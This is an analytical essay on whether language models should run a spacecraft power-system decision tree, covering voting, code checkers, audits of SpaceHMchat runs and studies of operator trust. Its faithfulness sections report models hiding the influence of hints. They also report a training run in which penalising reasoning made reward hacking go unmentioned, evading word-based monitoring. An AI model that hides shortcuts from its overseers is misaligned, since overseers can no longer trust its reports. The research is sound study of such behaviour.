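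#### Mistakes that the copies share

The formula assumes that the copies make mistakes independently. In a preliminary test on 10,000 moves, two runs never went wrong on the same move. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain, especially when the software repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them.

In a Tower of Hanoi test, one move needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in the published wrong answers, the model treated the first disk on one list as the top one. The prompt showed the order only through an example. A model could misread the sign of the battery current in the same way if the prompt shows the sign convention only through an example.

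In that case the right answer eventually won because it was still the most common one. When most copies make the same mistake, extra votes make the system more repeatable but less accurate, as the last row of the table shows. Suppose that 60 percent of answers take "each load" to mean "all loads". A single answer is wrong 60 percent of the time, but a vote that requires a lead of three is wrong 77 percent of the time.

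An average success rate doesn't show whether voting will help. A model might be right 95 percent of the time near the −0.1 A threshold. If every answer has a 5 percent chance of error, requiring a lead of three votes would almost eliminate the errors. But if the model is always right on 19 of every 20 sets of readings and always wrong on the other, voting would change nothing. To tell the two cases apart, engineers would have to ask the model about the same readings repeatedly.

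Meyerson and colleagues suggest varying the wording of the prompt or using different models to make shared errors less likely. Spacecraft operators could also have the server return "cannot decide" and pass the readings to a person when the vote is close, for example when no answer leads by three after seven votes.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a program could solve the puzzle exactly. They chose it to test how many simple steps a model can carry out without error, not because they needed the solution. An operator needs the work condition itself, so testing the model is not a good enough reason to make three model calls to check whether 0.24 is greater than 1.

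### The case for plain code

A program for the power-system tree is exact and repeatable, needs little computing power, and is much easier to test than a model. Engineers can cover every path, and values on both sides of every threshold, with a few dozen made-up sets of readings. A program that passes will give the same results on those readings until someone changes the code or the software beneath it, while a model that passes might still fail one of the same tests the next day.

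Code has faults too, since a wrong threshold in a program affects every satellite that uses it. Nandi and colleagues also object that traditional automation is brittle and laborious because people must first turn each procedure into formal rules. That objection is serious for customer service, where a procedure may rely on judgement and unwritten knowledge, but much weaker here because the Xi'an team already had to write a tree with numerical thresholds for the prompt.

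In *Are Diagnostic Concepts Within the Reach of LLMs?*, Sztyber-Betley, Chanthery and colleagues tested three OpenAI models on a harder kind of diagnosis, comparing their answers with correct answers from exact algorithms. The models received the equations and measurements of 23 arithmetic and logic circuits. They had to find contradictions between the two, then list every smallest set of broken components that could explain them. On a scale where 1 is perfect, o3-mini scored 0.92 for the contradictions and 0.78 for the lists, and the lists got worse as the circuits became more complex. The models did poorly when there were no contradictions to find, which on a spacecraft would mean false alarms about healthy equipment.

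These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do much better. Sztyber-Betley and colleagues also note that a remote model's response time depends on the network and has no firm upper limit. Better models won't solve that, although running one locally, as SpaceHMchat's users can, removes the network delay. For future systems, Sztyber-Betley's team suggests that a model coordinate specialised servers, each with its own diagnostic function, which is close to the fixed-program arrangement.

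#### When a model writes the program

Having a model write the program saves some labour, and people can inspect the code before it affects any spacecraft. The model should write the code only once, because nobody has time to review new code for every request, and it brings back the variation that a program should remove. In the circuit experiment, GPT-4o mini could write and run new Python code for every problem, and it still had the worst results for finding the sets of equations needed to test a circuit.

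Review can also miss mistakes. Schabert and Peters had to leave out a fourteenth field, warehouse inspection, because of a faulty tool in SOP-Bench. The tool was supposed to check whether a package's barcode matched, but its answer depended on whether the order number was even or odd. It disagreed with the benchmark's own answers in 62 of 150 cases. Claude wrote the code for SOP-Bench's tools and people checked the components, so this is probably a fault in model-written code that human reviewers missed.

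DeepSeek scored 57 percent in this field with the whole procedure in the prompt, mainly by ignoring the tool and reading the match from the input data. When given one step at a time, it used the faulty tool as instructed and scored 45 percent. Running the tool on the 150 known cases before release would have exposed the fault immediately, so engineers should test a model-written tree program on recordings with known work conditions as well as read the code.

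### Does the model have to run the tree?

People usually argue for using a language model because it can hold a conversation, interpret unclear requests, explain results and handle a variety of spacecraft. For each of these purposes, it may be enough for the model to call a program that runs the tree.

SpaceHMchat shows that this division of work is enough for conversation. Its model already calls existing programs to detect anomalies, and 250 of the 251 calls in the tests had the correct format. Di and colleagues recommend building important, frequently used tools into the system this way to keep the calls stable and control what the model may do. The same reasoning supports building in the decision tree.

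A model can format a call correctly and still request the wrong thing. In two of the published conversations, the English translation of the operator's question contains a different time from the Chinese original. If a model made that kind of mistake when calling a program, the program would return the correct work condition for the wrong time. The reply should therefore always state the satellite and the time that the program used. A model may also choose the wrong tool. In the first tests of SOP-Bench, models did so almost every time when the list of tools was much longer than the task required. A system with one tool for work conditions largely avoids this risk, but a control room with hundreds of programs would not.

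Unclear requests need a model, or at least a person, to interpret them. In the joint-supply run, the operator asked about "a few timestamps" around 19:38:27. A program can't act on "a few", but a model can turn it into a specific time range or ask what the operator meant. Once the request is exact, a program can handle it.

To explain a result, the program can return every test it ran, with the readings and the outcome, and the model can put this record into ordinary language. The model might misquote a number, so the program's output should appear next to the explanation. The record is a firmer basis for the operator than the model's account of its own comparisons, because it comes from the code that produced the result.

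The variety of spacecraft gives little reason to use a model for every check, even though different satellites have different sensors, thresholds and trees. Di and colleagues found that models can't yet extract the rules reliably from design documents, so people have to write a tree for each type of spacecraft anyway. They can then store it as a table for a general program about as easily as they can turn it into a prompt. A model could help to draft the table and match the sensor names, with engineers checking its work, but it would do this once per type of spacecraft rather than at every check.

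All seven steps in the power-system tree are numerical, but some trees contain questions that only a model or a person can answer. A step might depend on whether an operator's note mentions a planned test, or whether a customer's email is a complaint. A step server suits these mixed trees because code can answer the numerical questions and pick the branches, while the model answers only the questions about language.

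A model could also catch cases in which the tree gives the wrong state, such as when a panel voltage sensor is stuck at zero in sunlight. *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (Wu, 2025) goes further and lets a model overrule a diagnostic program. The program uses statistics to identify faults in rotating machines from their vibrations, and the model receives its result along with charts of the signal. On simulated data, the full system's accuracy was over 28 percentage points higher than that of the baseline models.

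That design makes sense for a statistical program, which can misjudge the evidence. A tree program applies the tree correctly even when the result is wrong about the spacecraft, so a model that overrules it replaces a known procedure with an unknown one. It would be safer to let the model add a warning, for example that the battery packs are charging although the program reports shadow, and to leave the program's result on the screen for the operator to judge.

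## What the recorded steps show and what they do not

To check a work condition after the fact, an operator needs a record of how the system reached it. SpaceHMchat displays every step, which Di and colleagues count among its main advantages. Such a display is stronger or weaker evidence depending on what wrote it and when during the run.

### Three kinds of record

The joint-supply run contains all three kinds. The model first produced thinking text for 20.3 seconds, which the published chat collapses. It then wrote its answer as numbered steps in the format the prompt requires. Below the answer, the chat software printed the token counts, 2,311 in and 1,958 out.

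| Record | Written by | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking text | The model, before its answer | The model wrote these words before it answered | Whether these words led to the answer |
| Formatted steps | The model, as its answer | Which readings, comparisons and branches the answer rests on, so that anyone can check them | Whether the model used them to reach the result |
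| Software log | Code outside the model, during the run | What went into the model, what came out and when | Why that input led to that output |

A model may write the formatted steps when it already has the result. In another published run, the model concludes in its thinking text that the condition "should be CV charging, sunlit area, no task" (CV means constant voltage) before it begins the answer with step 1. It had already gone through at least the first two steps of the tree in its thinking, so the early conclusion is no sign of a shortcut. But the numbered steps are then a write-up of earlier reasoning and can differ from it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines such differences between the thinking and the answers of openly available reasoning models.

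The token counts show how long the model's input was, but not whether it contained the right readings. A useful log would hold the full prompt with the readings, the model version and settings, the unedited output and the time. A step server's log would also show the order of the questions, but it would contain "yes" at step 2 whether the model compared the currents with 0.5 A or guessed. The log records the operation that decided the branch only when code makes the comparison.

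### An audit of two runs

The results of the charging run and the joint-supply run both match the tree. Di and colleagues don't state whether either run was among the fifty scored tasks.

In the charging run, step 4 lists battery currents down to −0.164 A, but step 7 gives their range as −0.126 to 0 A. The lower end is the lowest reading of pack 4 alone. The upper end matches no battery reading in step 4, although several load currents in the same answer are 0 A. A longer time window can't explain the difference, because the range would still have to include −0.164 A.

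This is probably a copying error that the model made while condensing many readings into one range. Other readings in the answer support the values in step 4. The charge regulator supplies about 0.8 A and almost none of it reaches the bus, so it must be going into the batteries. The platform has five packs, two of them without sensors. If all five charge at the average rate from step 4, they take in 0.74 A, which is close to the regulator's output. At 0.126 A each, the maximum in step 7, they would take in only 0.63 A.

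The two steps also contradict each other. The answer recorded at step 4 is that all packs are below −0.1 A. If a pack had been at 0 A, the answer would have been no and the result would have been trickle charging.

In the joint-supply run, the model recorded a normal inspection even though load 1 alone uses 29.1 W, more than the 26.3 W for all the loads together. The answer contains enough other readings to look for the cause of the mismatch. The table uses typical values, and an asterisk marks a value calculated from the other two in its row.

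| Where | Voltage | Current | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 16.26 V | 1.851 A | 30.1 W* |
| Load 1 | 11.44 V | 2.544 A | 29.1 W |
| All loads together | 10.96 V | 2.40 A* | 26.3 W |

One load can't draw more current than all the loads together, so at least one of these readings is wrong or mislabelled. A copying error is unlikely because the figures for each reading are consistent. For load 1, voltage times current gives exactly the quoted power at both ends of the range. For the combined loads, power divided by voltage gives 2.40 A at both ends. More likely, one sensor is badly calibrated or the sensors don't cover the same equipment. The bus reading slightly favours load 1's reading, because it leaves 1 W for losses on the way to the loads if that reading is right and almost 4 W if the combined reading is right.

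If load 1's reading is right, the inspection should have failed, because step 7 limits the combined loads to 27 W. The model applied the limit correctly to a total reading that was probably too low. The tree has no step to check whether the individual loads add up to the total, which would have exposed the discrepancy. The prompt's general instruction to raise an alarm for abnormal features covered this case, but the model raised none.

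The inspection was also incomplete. It lists 26 of the 33 sensors, with limits for 14 of them, and omits seven, including the power of load 1. The charging run's inspection lists all 33 sensors as ranges but includes no limits, only the statement that everything is normal.

#### Why the scores miss both problems

A score for correct conclusions compares the last line of the answer with the true label. No branch depends on the range in step 7 of the charging run. In the joint-supply run, both 29.1 W and 26.3 W exceed the 17.7 W that the panels produce. Both answers would therefore receive full marks.

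The scores for individual steps might not help either. Di and colleagues count steps with the right inference and steps without contradictions, and their definitions don't mention comparing the quoted numbers with the data file. In both runs the conflicting numbers are in different steps, so a grader who judged one step at a time could pass every step.

Either problem could change the result for different telemetry. If the model overlooked packs 2 and 3 at step 4, as it apparently did at step 7, it would miss an open circuit in either one. If the panels produced 28 W, the tree would lead to joint supply using load 1's reading but to shunt using the combined reading. The repaired tree's 1 W tolerance at step 3 is too narrow for sensors that disagree by 2.8 W, so engineers would have to find the cause of the disagreement or widen the tolerance.

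### A checker for step records

Software can find copying errors reliably if the model writes each step in a form that a program can read. The entry for step 4 of the charging run, with the first reading from each pack, might look like this:

```
{ "step": 4,
  "readings": { "pack_2_current": -0.159,
                "pack_3_current": -0.164,
                "pack_4_current": -0.123 },
  "test": "all below -0.100",
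  "answer": "yes",
  "next": 5 }
```

The checker needs the original telemetry, the table of steps and the limits for each sensor. It then works through the record as follows.

1. Parse each entry. Reject the record if a field is missing or the name of a channel is unknown.
2. Match every quoted reading to the source data by channel and time, and allow for rounding. A search for the number anywhere in the data is not enough. It would accept the 0 A in the charging run, because the load channels contain that value.
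3. Recompute the comparison from the source data rather than from the quoted readings, and reject the record if the answer differs.
4. Look up the next step for that answer in the table and compare it with the one in the entry.
5. Reject gaps. The record must start at step 1, every entry must lead to the one after it, and step 7 must cover all 33 sensors. The final line must give the state that belongs to the last branch.

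The charging run would fail at the second point, because the lowest battery current in the source data is presumably −0.164 A, not −0.126 A. The joint-supply run would fail at the fifth point because seven sensors are missing. If the model added readings for those sensors and they were within their limits, the record would pass even though it lists 29.1 W for one load and 26.3 W for all loads combined. Both numbers probably match the data file. The checker applies only the rules in the tree, so engineers would have to add a rule that compares the loads with their total.

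#### If the checker already is the tree

One objection is that the program could have produced every accepted result without the model. The checker must contain the whole tree to recompute every comparison and look up every next step, and it accepts a record only when the model took the branches that the program would have taken. The model can influence the work condition only by agreeing or causing a rejection.

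If a tree contains only numerical questions, a complete checker contains the tree, so an operator who has one should use it instead of the model to determine the state. A weaker checker that only matches quoted readings to the data doesn't contain the tree, but it would miss a wrong comparison or a jump to the wrong question.

A checker is still useful for other purposes. If the model's job is to explain the program's result in ordinary language, a checker can prevent misquotes by comparing the model's numbers with the source data. Engineers can also use a checker to measure how often a model makes mistakes. A disagreement between the program and the model can reveal ambiguous wording in the tree, such as "each load", that the programmer interpreted one way and the model another.

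In a mixed tree, code can check the numerical steps completely, but a question about an operator's note has no formula to recompute. A second model might check the answer to such a question, and it will sometimes be wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse systems that check each step, retry after a rejection and keep the first answer that passes. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is

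w / (1 − r)

where w is the chance that an attempt is wrong and passes anyway, and r is the chance that the check rejects an attempt.

Suppose the model answers a language question wrongly 5 percent of the time, and the check catches four out of five wrong answers and never rejects a right one. Then w is 0.01, r is 0.04, and about one accepted answer in 96 is wrong. Allowing up to three attempts cuts total failures from 5 percent to just over 1 percent, because the system almost never runs out of attempts. But the one in 96 stays the same however many retries the system allows, so only a better model or a better check can lower it. By the formula from Liu and colleagues, a path with four such steps fails less than once in a thousand runs only if fewer than about one in 4,000 accepted answers is wrong.

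Like the voting formula, the calculation assumes that attempts are independent. Liu and colleagues also point out that checking an extracted answer doesn't verify the reasoning that came with it.

### Whether the reasoning produced the answer

A record can pass every check and still not describe how the model got its result. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. Nobody can read that process directly from a network, so researchers mostly test for inconsistent behaviour instead, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains.

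The best-known experiments are in Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Chen, Benton and colleagues gave two reasoning models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer. The hint might be a remark from the user or an answer key in the data that came with the question. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so the team checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

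Operators often hint at the answer they expect, for example by writing "it should be charging by now, please confirm." The model could follow such a hint and then write out steps that never mention it. If the readings were clear, the steps would contradict a false hint and a checker would catch the mismatch. But the mistake might go unnoticed if there were no checker and the reading was ambiguous, such as a battery current near −0.1 A.

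Whether a model mentions an influence seems to depend on the kind of influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. If this pattern holds more widely, the recorded reasoning is least likely to reveal a hint's influence when the hint is right, and scoring the answers won't reveal it either. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that whether a model mentions a cue also depends on where and how the cue reaches it.

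Unfaithful reasoning also appears without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* includes cases in which models gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and justified each with a different argument. Thinking models did better than others but were not entirely faithful. Engineers can easily run this test by asking both whether load 1 uses more power than the panels produce and whether the panels produce more power than load 1 uses. Two yeses would mean that at least one of the comparisons the model wrote down did not determine its answer.

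Other researchers cut the model's reasoning short or insert a mistake to see whether the answer changes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reviews such work, in which models often reached the right answer anyway. This helps accuracy, but it makes the recorded steps a less reliable account of how the model reached its answer, since the answer didn't fully depend on them. The wrong range in the charging run is weaker evidence of this kind, because it comes after the step that determined the state.

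#### When training changes the record

In October 2026 Google described a small training run that accidentally tested how training pressure affects a model's written reasoning. The run penalized reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, and by mistake the penalty also applied to the model's reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

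During training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. In a similar run without the penalty on the reasoning, talk about hacking stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in such talk.

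SpaceHMchat's work-condition task uses a prompt rather than extra training, so its developers didn't create this problem. If a team did train a model on the tree, it would be safer to reward only what code can compare with the telemetry, such as the quoted readings, than to reward tidy, confident steps. It would also be safer to leave the thinking text out of the reward. Rewarding "Inspection Normal" without supporting readings would teach the model to write that phrase whether or not the telemetry justified it.

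Operators can't simply look up how faithful a given model is, because no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, as *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently. Even a good score would need careful interpretation, because methods that improve one measure of faithfulness may not improve another, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes.

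#### A test for the power-system tree

A team can test its own tree more directly. *Position* (2026) describes a method of changing the factors a model called decisive and checking whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. In the charging run, the decisive factor at step 5 was that pack 2 never gained more than 0.05 V between readings; its largest rise was 0.002 V. If engineers lower the threshold in the prompt to 0.001 V, the same reasoning should lead to constant-current charging. A model that chose constant-voltage charging because 16.78 V looks like a nearly full battery would probably give the same answer as before.

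Changing the threshold is a better test than changing the telemetry. If engineers raised the panel power in the joint-supply run to 35 W and changed nothing else, the batteries would still be discharging for no reason. A model that refused to answer "shunt" might then be responding sensibly to impossible readings rather than ignoring its own steps.

### Does the tree need written reasoning?

Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave a good reply to the hint experiments in *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"* (2025). They argued that following a hint such as "the answer is C" takes no work, so a model doesn't need to write anything about it. When they used hints that were too complicated to follow without working them out, the models almost always wrote the working down. On this view, written reasoning is a trustworthy record to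 the extent that the model can't do the task without it.

The longest path through the power-system tree has five steps, including the inspection. The dictionary test by Sinha and colleagues suggests that a model would need to write out its steps to follow a path that long, since DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete even four lookups and additions when it had to answer directly. But each total in that test depended on the one before. Because the tree's comparisons don't depend on each other, a network can in principle make several at once and combine them in a single pass. Identifying dark panels with an active load takes only two easy comparisons, so a strong model can very likely name that state without writing any steps. The steps it does write are then weak evidence of how it reached its answer.

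Distinguishing the kinds of charging is harder because step 5 requires subtraction across a window of readings. The inspection probably needs written work the most, since it covers 33 sensors, each with its own limit. However, the prompt allows the model to shorten this step to two words, and the model got it wrong in the charging run.

Of the four prompts in the proposed experiment, the one with the tree but no written steps would test whether the model needs to write the steps to get the right result. If it still gets nearly everything right, the steps are optional and the record shows little about what caused the result. If accuracy collapses, the model depends on the writing. But that would be evidence mainly for the importance of the thinking text, where the model works through the tree first, and less for that of the formatted steps that follow. A team that wants a record of what caused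 the result would have to store the thinking text as well, although it is much harder for a checker to parse.

The answer may differ for the next model. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique for reasoning outside the usual written sequence. A network with this technique generally runs some of its layers repeatedly before it produces the next token, so it can do more computation without writing it down. Engineers who rely on written steps because an older model needed them would have to repeat the result-only test whenever they change models.

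## How displayed reasoning affects operator trust

A record of the steps is useful in a control room only if it helps operators accept right results and reject wrong ones. Di and colleagues write that displaying every step improves transparency and usability, but none of their 23 measures records whether operators trusted the right answers. An earlier study of language models in space, Maranto's *LLMSat* (2024), has the same gap. It put a language model in charge of a simulated spacecraft and asked what advantages a controller that uses ordinary language has over rules or conventional neural networks. Explanations that operators can read are an obvious candidate. But the tests, run in a spaceflight video game, measured how well the model carried out its missions, so they couldn't show how such explanations affect operators.

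### Why more trust can be a loss

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An operator with no time to check a result may rely on it without trusting it. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, which in working conditions mostly means how often the system is right.

Lee and See give examples of operators trusting automation too much and too little. The automated navigation of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines overreliance on a single answer as accepting a wrong AI prediction, and underreliance as rejecting a right one.

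A display that makes operators trust every result more reduces underreliance but increases overreliance. Suppose a system gives 990 right and 10 wrong results, and a new display raises operators' acceptance rate from 90 to 98 percent for right and wrong results alike. Operators then accept about 79 more right results and 0.8 more wrong ones. If rejecting a right result wastes five minutes, the display saves 6.6 hours. The display is a net gain only if accepting a wrong result wastes less than about eight hours, and a wrong work condition that hides a battery fault could easily waste more.

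Trust should also be higher where the system is more capable. Lee and See use "resolution" for how precisely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. A model might be right 99.9 percent of the time on clear readings and 80 percent of the time near a threshold. If one reading in 20 is near a threshold, the model is right about 99 percent of the time overall. An operator who trusts every result at that average will trust the results near a threshold far too much.

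Automation bias and complacency make this worse. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. Complacency is poor monitoring of a system that usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reports that complacency occurs when operators have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Most control rooms meet these conditions. Experience won't necessarily correct complacency. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 answers, an operator who asks it 20 questions a day will meet one error every 50 working days on average, and may not recognise it.

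### Experiments with displayed reasoning

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. For each candidate, participants made their own decision, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then made a final decision. One group saw none of the model's reasoning, another saw a short version, and a third saw a long version. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the model both had ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which counted most towards the correct answer. The team told participants that the model didn't have this rating.

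In this second half, participants agreed with the model 77.3 percent of the time without reasoning, 81.3 percent with the short version and 81.7 percent with the long one. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 points for people who saw no reasoning, but by only 16.2 and 15.0 points for the other two groups. These effects are small, and the participants were not experts in the task. Still, participants who saw reasoning made less use of information the model lacked, and shortening the reasoning hardly helped. Operators often have such information, such as knowledge of a planned test or of a sensor that gave faulty readings last week.

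Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in the reasoning itself. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short scenario, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's reasoning. The table gives the share of participants who reported an error and their average ratings on a 1–7 scale.

| Reasoning shown | Reported an error | Agreement with verdict | Trust in the system |
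|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Missing steps were by far the hardest errors for participants to notice, and they barely reduced agreement. Compared with neutral wording, confident wording such as "clearly" or "without doubt" lowered the odds that a participant reported an error by about 39 percent. It had no significant effect on agreement or trust.

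Park and colleagues chose moral questions as a worst case, and such questions have no readings to check against, so operators should do better with numbers. But the SpaceHMchat format also makes omissions easy, since the prompt lets the model reduce a 33-sensor inspection to two words. In the joint-supply run, the model left seven sensors out of the inspection, and a reader who sees the other 26 listed neatly has little reason to count them.

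Medical studies of AI explanations have given mixed results. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) found in an experiment with 28 clinicians that more explanation did not always improve their trust or their diagnosis of breast cancer. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians in a *Nature Medicine* study did best when they saw only the model's prediction.

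Correct explanations can also mislead users into agreeing with an AI when it is wrong, as *Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports for medical imaging. The same could happen on a spacecraft if a panel voltage sensor were stuck at zero in full sunlight. The model would write that the reading is 0 V and that 0 is not greater than 1, then follow the correct branch to "shadow". An operator who checked each line would find no error and might accept the wrong answer.

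### The Daphne trials

The experiments that most closely resemble work in a spacecraft control room come from Texas A&M University. Its assistant, Daphne, monitors a crewed spacecraft's life-support readings, such as oxygen and carbon dioxide. When a value leaves its normal range, Daphne alerts the crew, suggests causes and offers procedures.

*Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne AT* (Josan, 2022) describes a test in a virtual model of HERA, a NASA habitat for simulated missions. Participants faced five anomalies with Daphne and five without. Texas A&M Engineering reports that the participants, who were graduate students, resolved more anomalies in less time with Daphne's help. The team then tested Daphne in the real HERA, with crews of engineers, pilots and other professionals who stayed for 45 days. Daphne had no significant effect on how long these crews took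 to resolve anomalies. Daniel Selva, who leads the project, thinks that differences in training and experience partly explain why the results differed.

Surveys of trust in these trials are hard to interpret. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) reports an average score of 30.7 for 12 students in the laboratory. The 16 professionals in HERA averaged 26.0 when they worked alone and 30.6 when they worked in groups of four. Each average has a standard error of about 3, so the gap between students and professionals could be chance. The scores also don't measure whether anyone accepted wrong advice.

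In a later experiment, Dutta, Josan and colleagues divided 30 people among versions of an assistant with high, medium and low accuracy (*Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, 2025). Everyone worked one session with explanations and one without. Participants performed better and trusted the assistant more with explanations. The assistant's accuracy affected their performance but had no significant effect on their trust.

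Explanations helped with the task, whereas in the hiring experiment they made people use their own knowledge less. Trust did not measurably change with accuracy, although it should. With only about ten people at each level, this experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Detailed explanations seem to matter most in uncertain cases. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) compared rough likelihoods in words with numerical likelihoods and detailed justifications. The detailed version improved performance particularly when the diagnosis was very uncertain. Trials of language-model assistants with astronauts have not yet tested this. *Human-AI Interaction in Space* (Hilgers, Vanderdonckt and Vatavu, 2025) tested an assistant called Harmony with seven people on a simulated Mars mission, but studied user experience.

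### When checking is worth the effort

The effort needed to check an explanation helps account for some of this disagreement. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises research finding that explanations can increase reliance without improving decisions, and that their value depends on the effort of using them. An explanation helps if checking it takes less effort than redoing the task. Otherwise, a careful operator will redo the task and a busy one will accept the answer, and neither gains much from the explanation.

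A rough calculation makes this more precise. Let q be the chance that a result is wrong, L the cost of accepting a wrong result, C the cost of a check, d the share of errors it catches, and R the cost of redoing the task correctly. Checking is better than simply accepting the result if

C < d × q × L

and better than redoing the task if

C + (1 − d) × q × L < R

Suppose a wrong result wastes ten hours of work and a check catches 80 percent of errors. If one result in 1,000 is wrong, checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than 29 seconds (0.8 × 0.001 × 10 hours), so it makes sense for an operator to skim past numbered steps that would take two minutes to check. Near a threshold, where one result in 20 might be wrong, a check is better than none if it takes less than 24 minutes. But the errors it misses still waste an average of six minutes per result, so an operator who can work through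 the tree themselves in five minutes should do that instead.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, made checking easier. They gave 125 participants solutions to school maths problems, each with four to seven steps, and asked whether the solution was right and, if not, which step was wrong. One group read ordinary text, while the others could use an interactive version that kept the problem in view beside the solution and gave each variable its own colour.

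| Display | Errors detected | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 64.7 s |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 60 s |
| Lines of simple code | 82.5% | 60 s |
| Diagram of the steps | 85.6% | 57.9 s |

Participants caught more errors in slightly less time, which is encouraging because a decision tree is easy to draw as a diagram. However, 450 of the solutions were wrong and only 50 were right, and participants knew their job was to find errors. Operators of a good system would see hundreds of correct results for every wrong one. The experiment also had no group that solved the problems from scratch, so it can't show whether checking the solutions took less effort than redoing them.

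### One step shown in two ways

At step 4 of the charging run, the model had to decide whether the battery packs were charging at more than 0.1 A. A display might show only the sentence "The battery currents are below the threshold of −0.1 A, so the answer is yes."

To check it, an operator has to open the data file, find the right moment and the right three channels out of 33, remember that a minus sign means charging, and compare each value with the threshold. That is the whole of step 4, so the sentence has saved no work. The alternative is to show the evidence, as in this example with the first reading from each pack (the time is invented):

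| Source | Reading | Threshold | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack 2 current, 10:15:00 | Charging at 0.159 A | 0.100 A | 0.059 A |
| Pack 3 current, 10:15:00 | Charging at 0.164 A | 0.100 A | 0.064 A |
| Pack 4 current, 10:15:00 | Charging at 0.123 A | 0.100 A | 0.023 A |

Checking the answer now takes a few seconds. The table also shows that pack 4 is much closer to the threshold than the others, which isn't clear from the sentence. Its three readings in that run differ by only 0.003 A, so a margin of 0.023 A is comfortable. If the readings varied by 0.03 A, the same margin would mean very little, so a display should also show the scatter.

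Code has to fill in the table from the telemetry, because if the model does it, a copying error will look as official as a correct reading. A link to the data is a poor substitute for the reading itself, because people may trust the link without opening it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support the answer.

Operators can independently verify a model's advice at the moment of decision because the readings have already arrived. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that this isn't possible in many decision-support settings. Once code has done the subtraction, operators don't need to repeat it and can consider whether the readings make sense together.

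### Can junior staff run the tree?

Di and colleagues want junior assistants to be able to get the work condition by asking for it, without understanding the principles behind it. They argue that no operator could staff hundreds of round-the-clock teams with senior experts, given that Starlink plans about 42,000 satellites and China's GW constellation about 13,000. Specialists would write the decision tree once and then handle difficult faults. When a junior assistant met a new problem, an expert would solve it and add the solution to the system.

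Some evidence supports this. Daphne's benefit was clearer for students than for trained crews. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, doctors who didn't specialise in reading X-rays gained considerably from advice with marks on the image. But all the advice in that experiment was correct, so it doesn't show whether less expert people would notice wrong advice.

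A wrong branch is particularly hard to notice without the principles. If the model takes "each load" to mean "all loads" in the joint-supply run, it reports trickle charging with no task, although every comparison in its answer is true. Someone who knows only how to compare numbers will approve it, while someone who knows how the power system works will object that a load drawing 2.5 A is a running task and that positive battery currents mean the packs are discharging.

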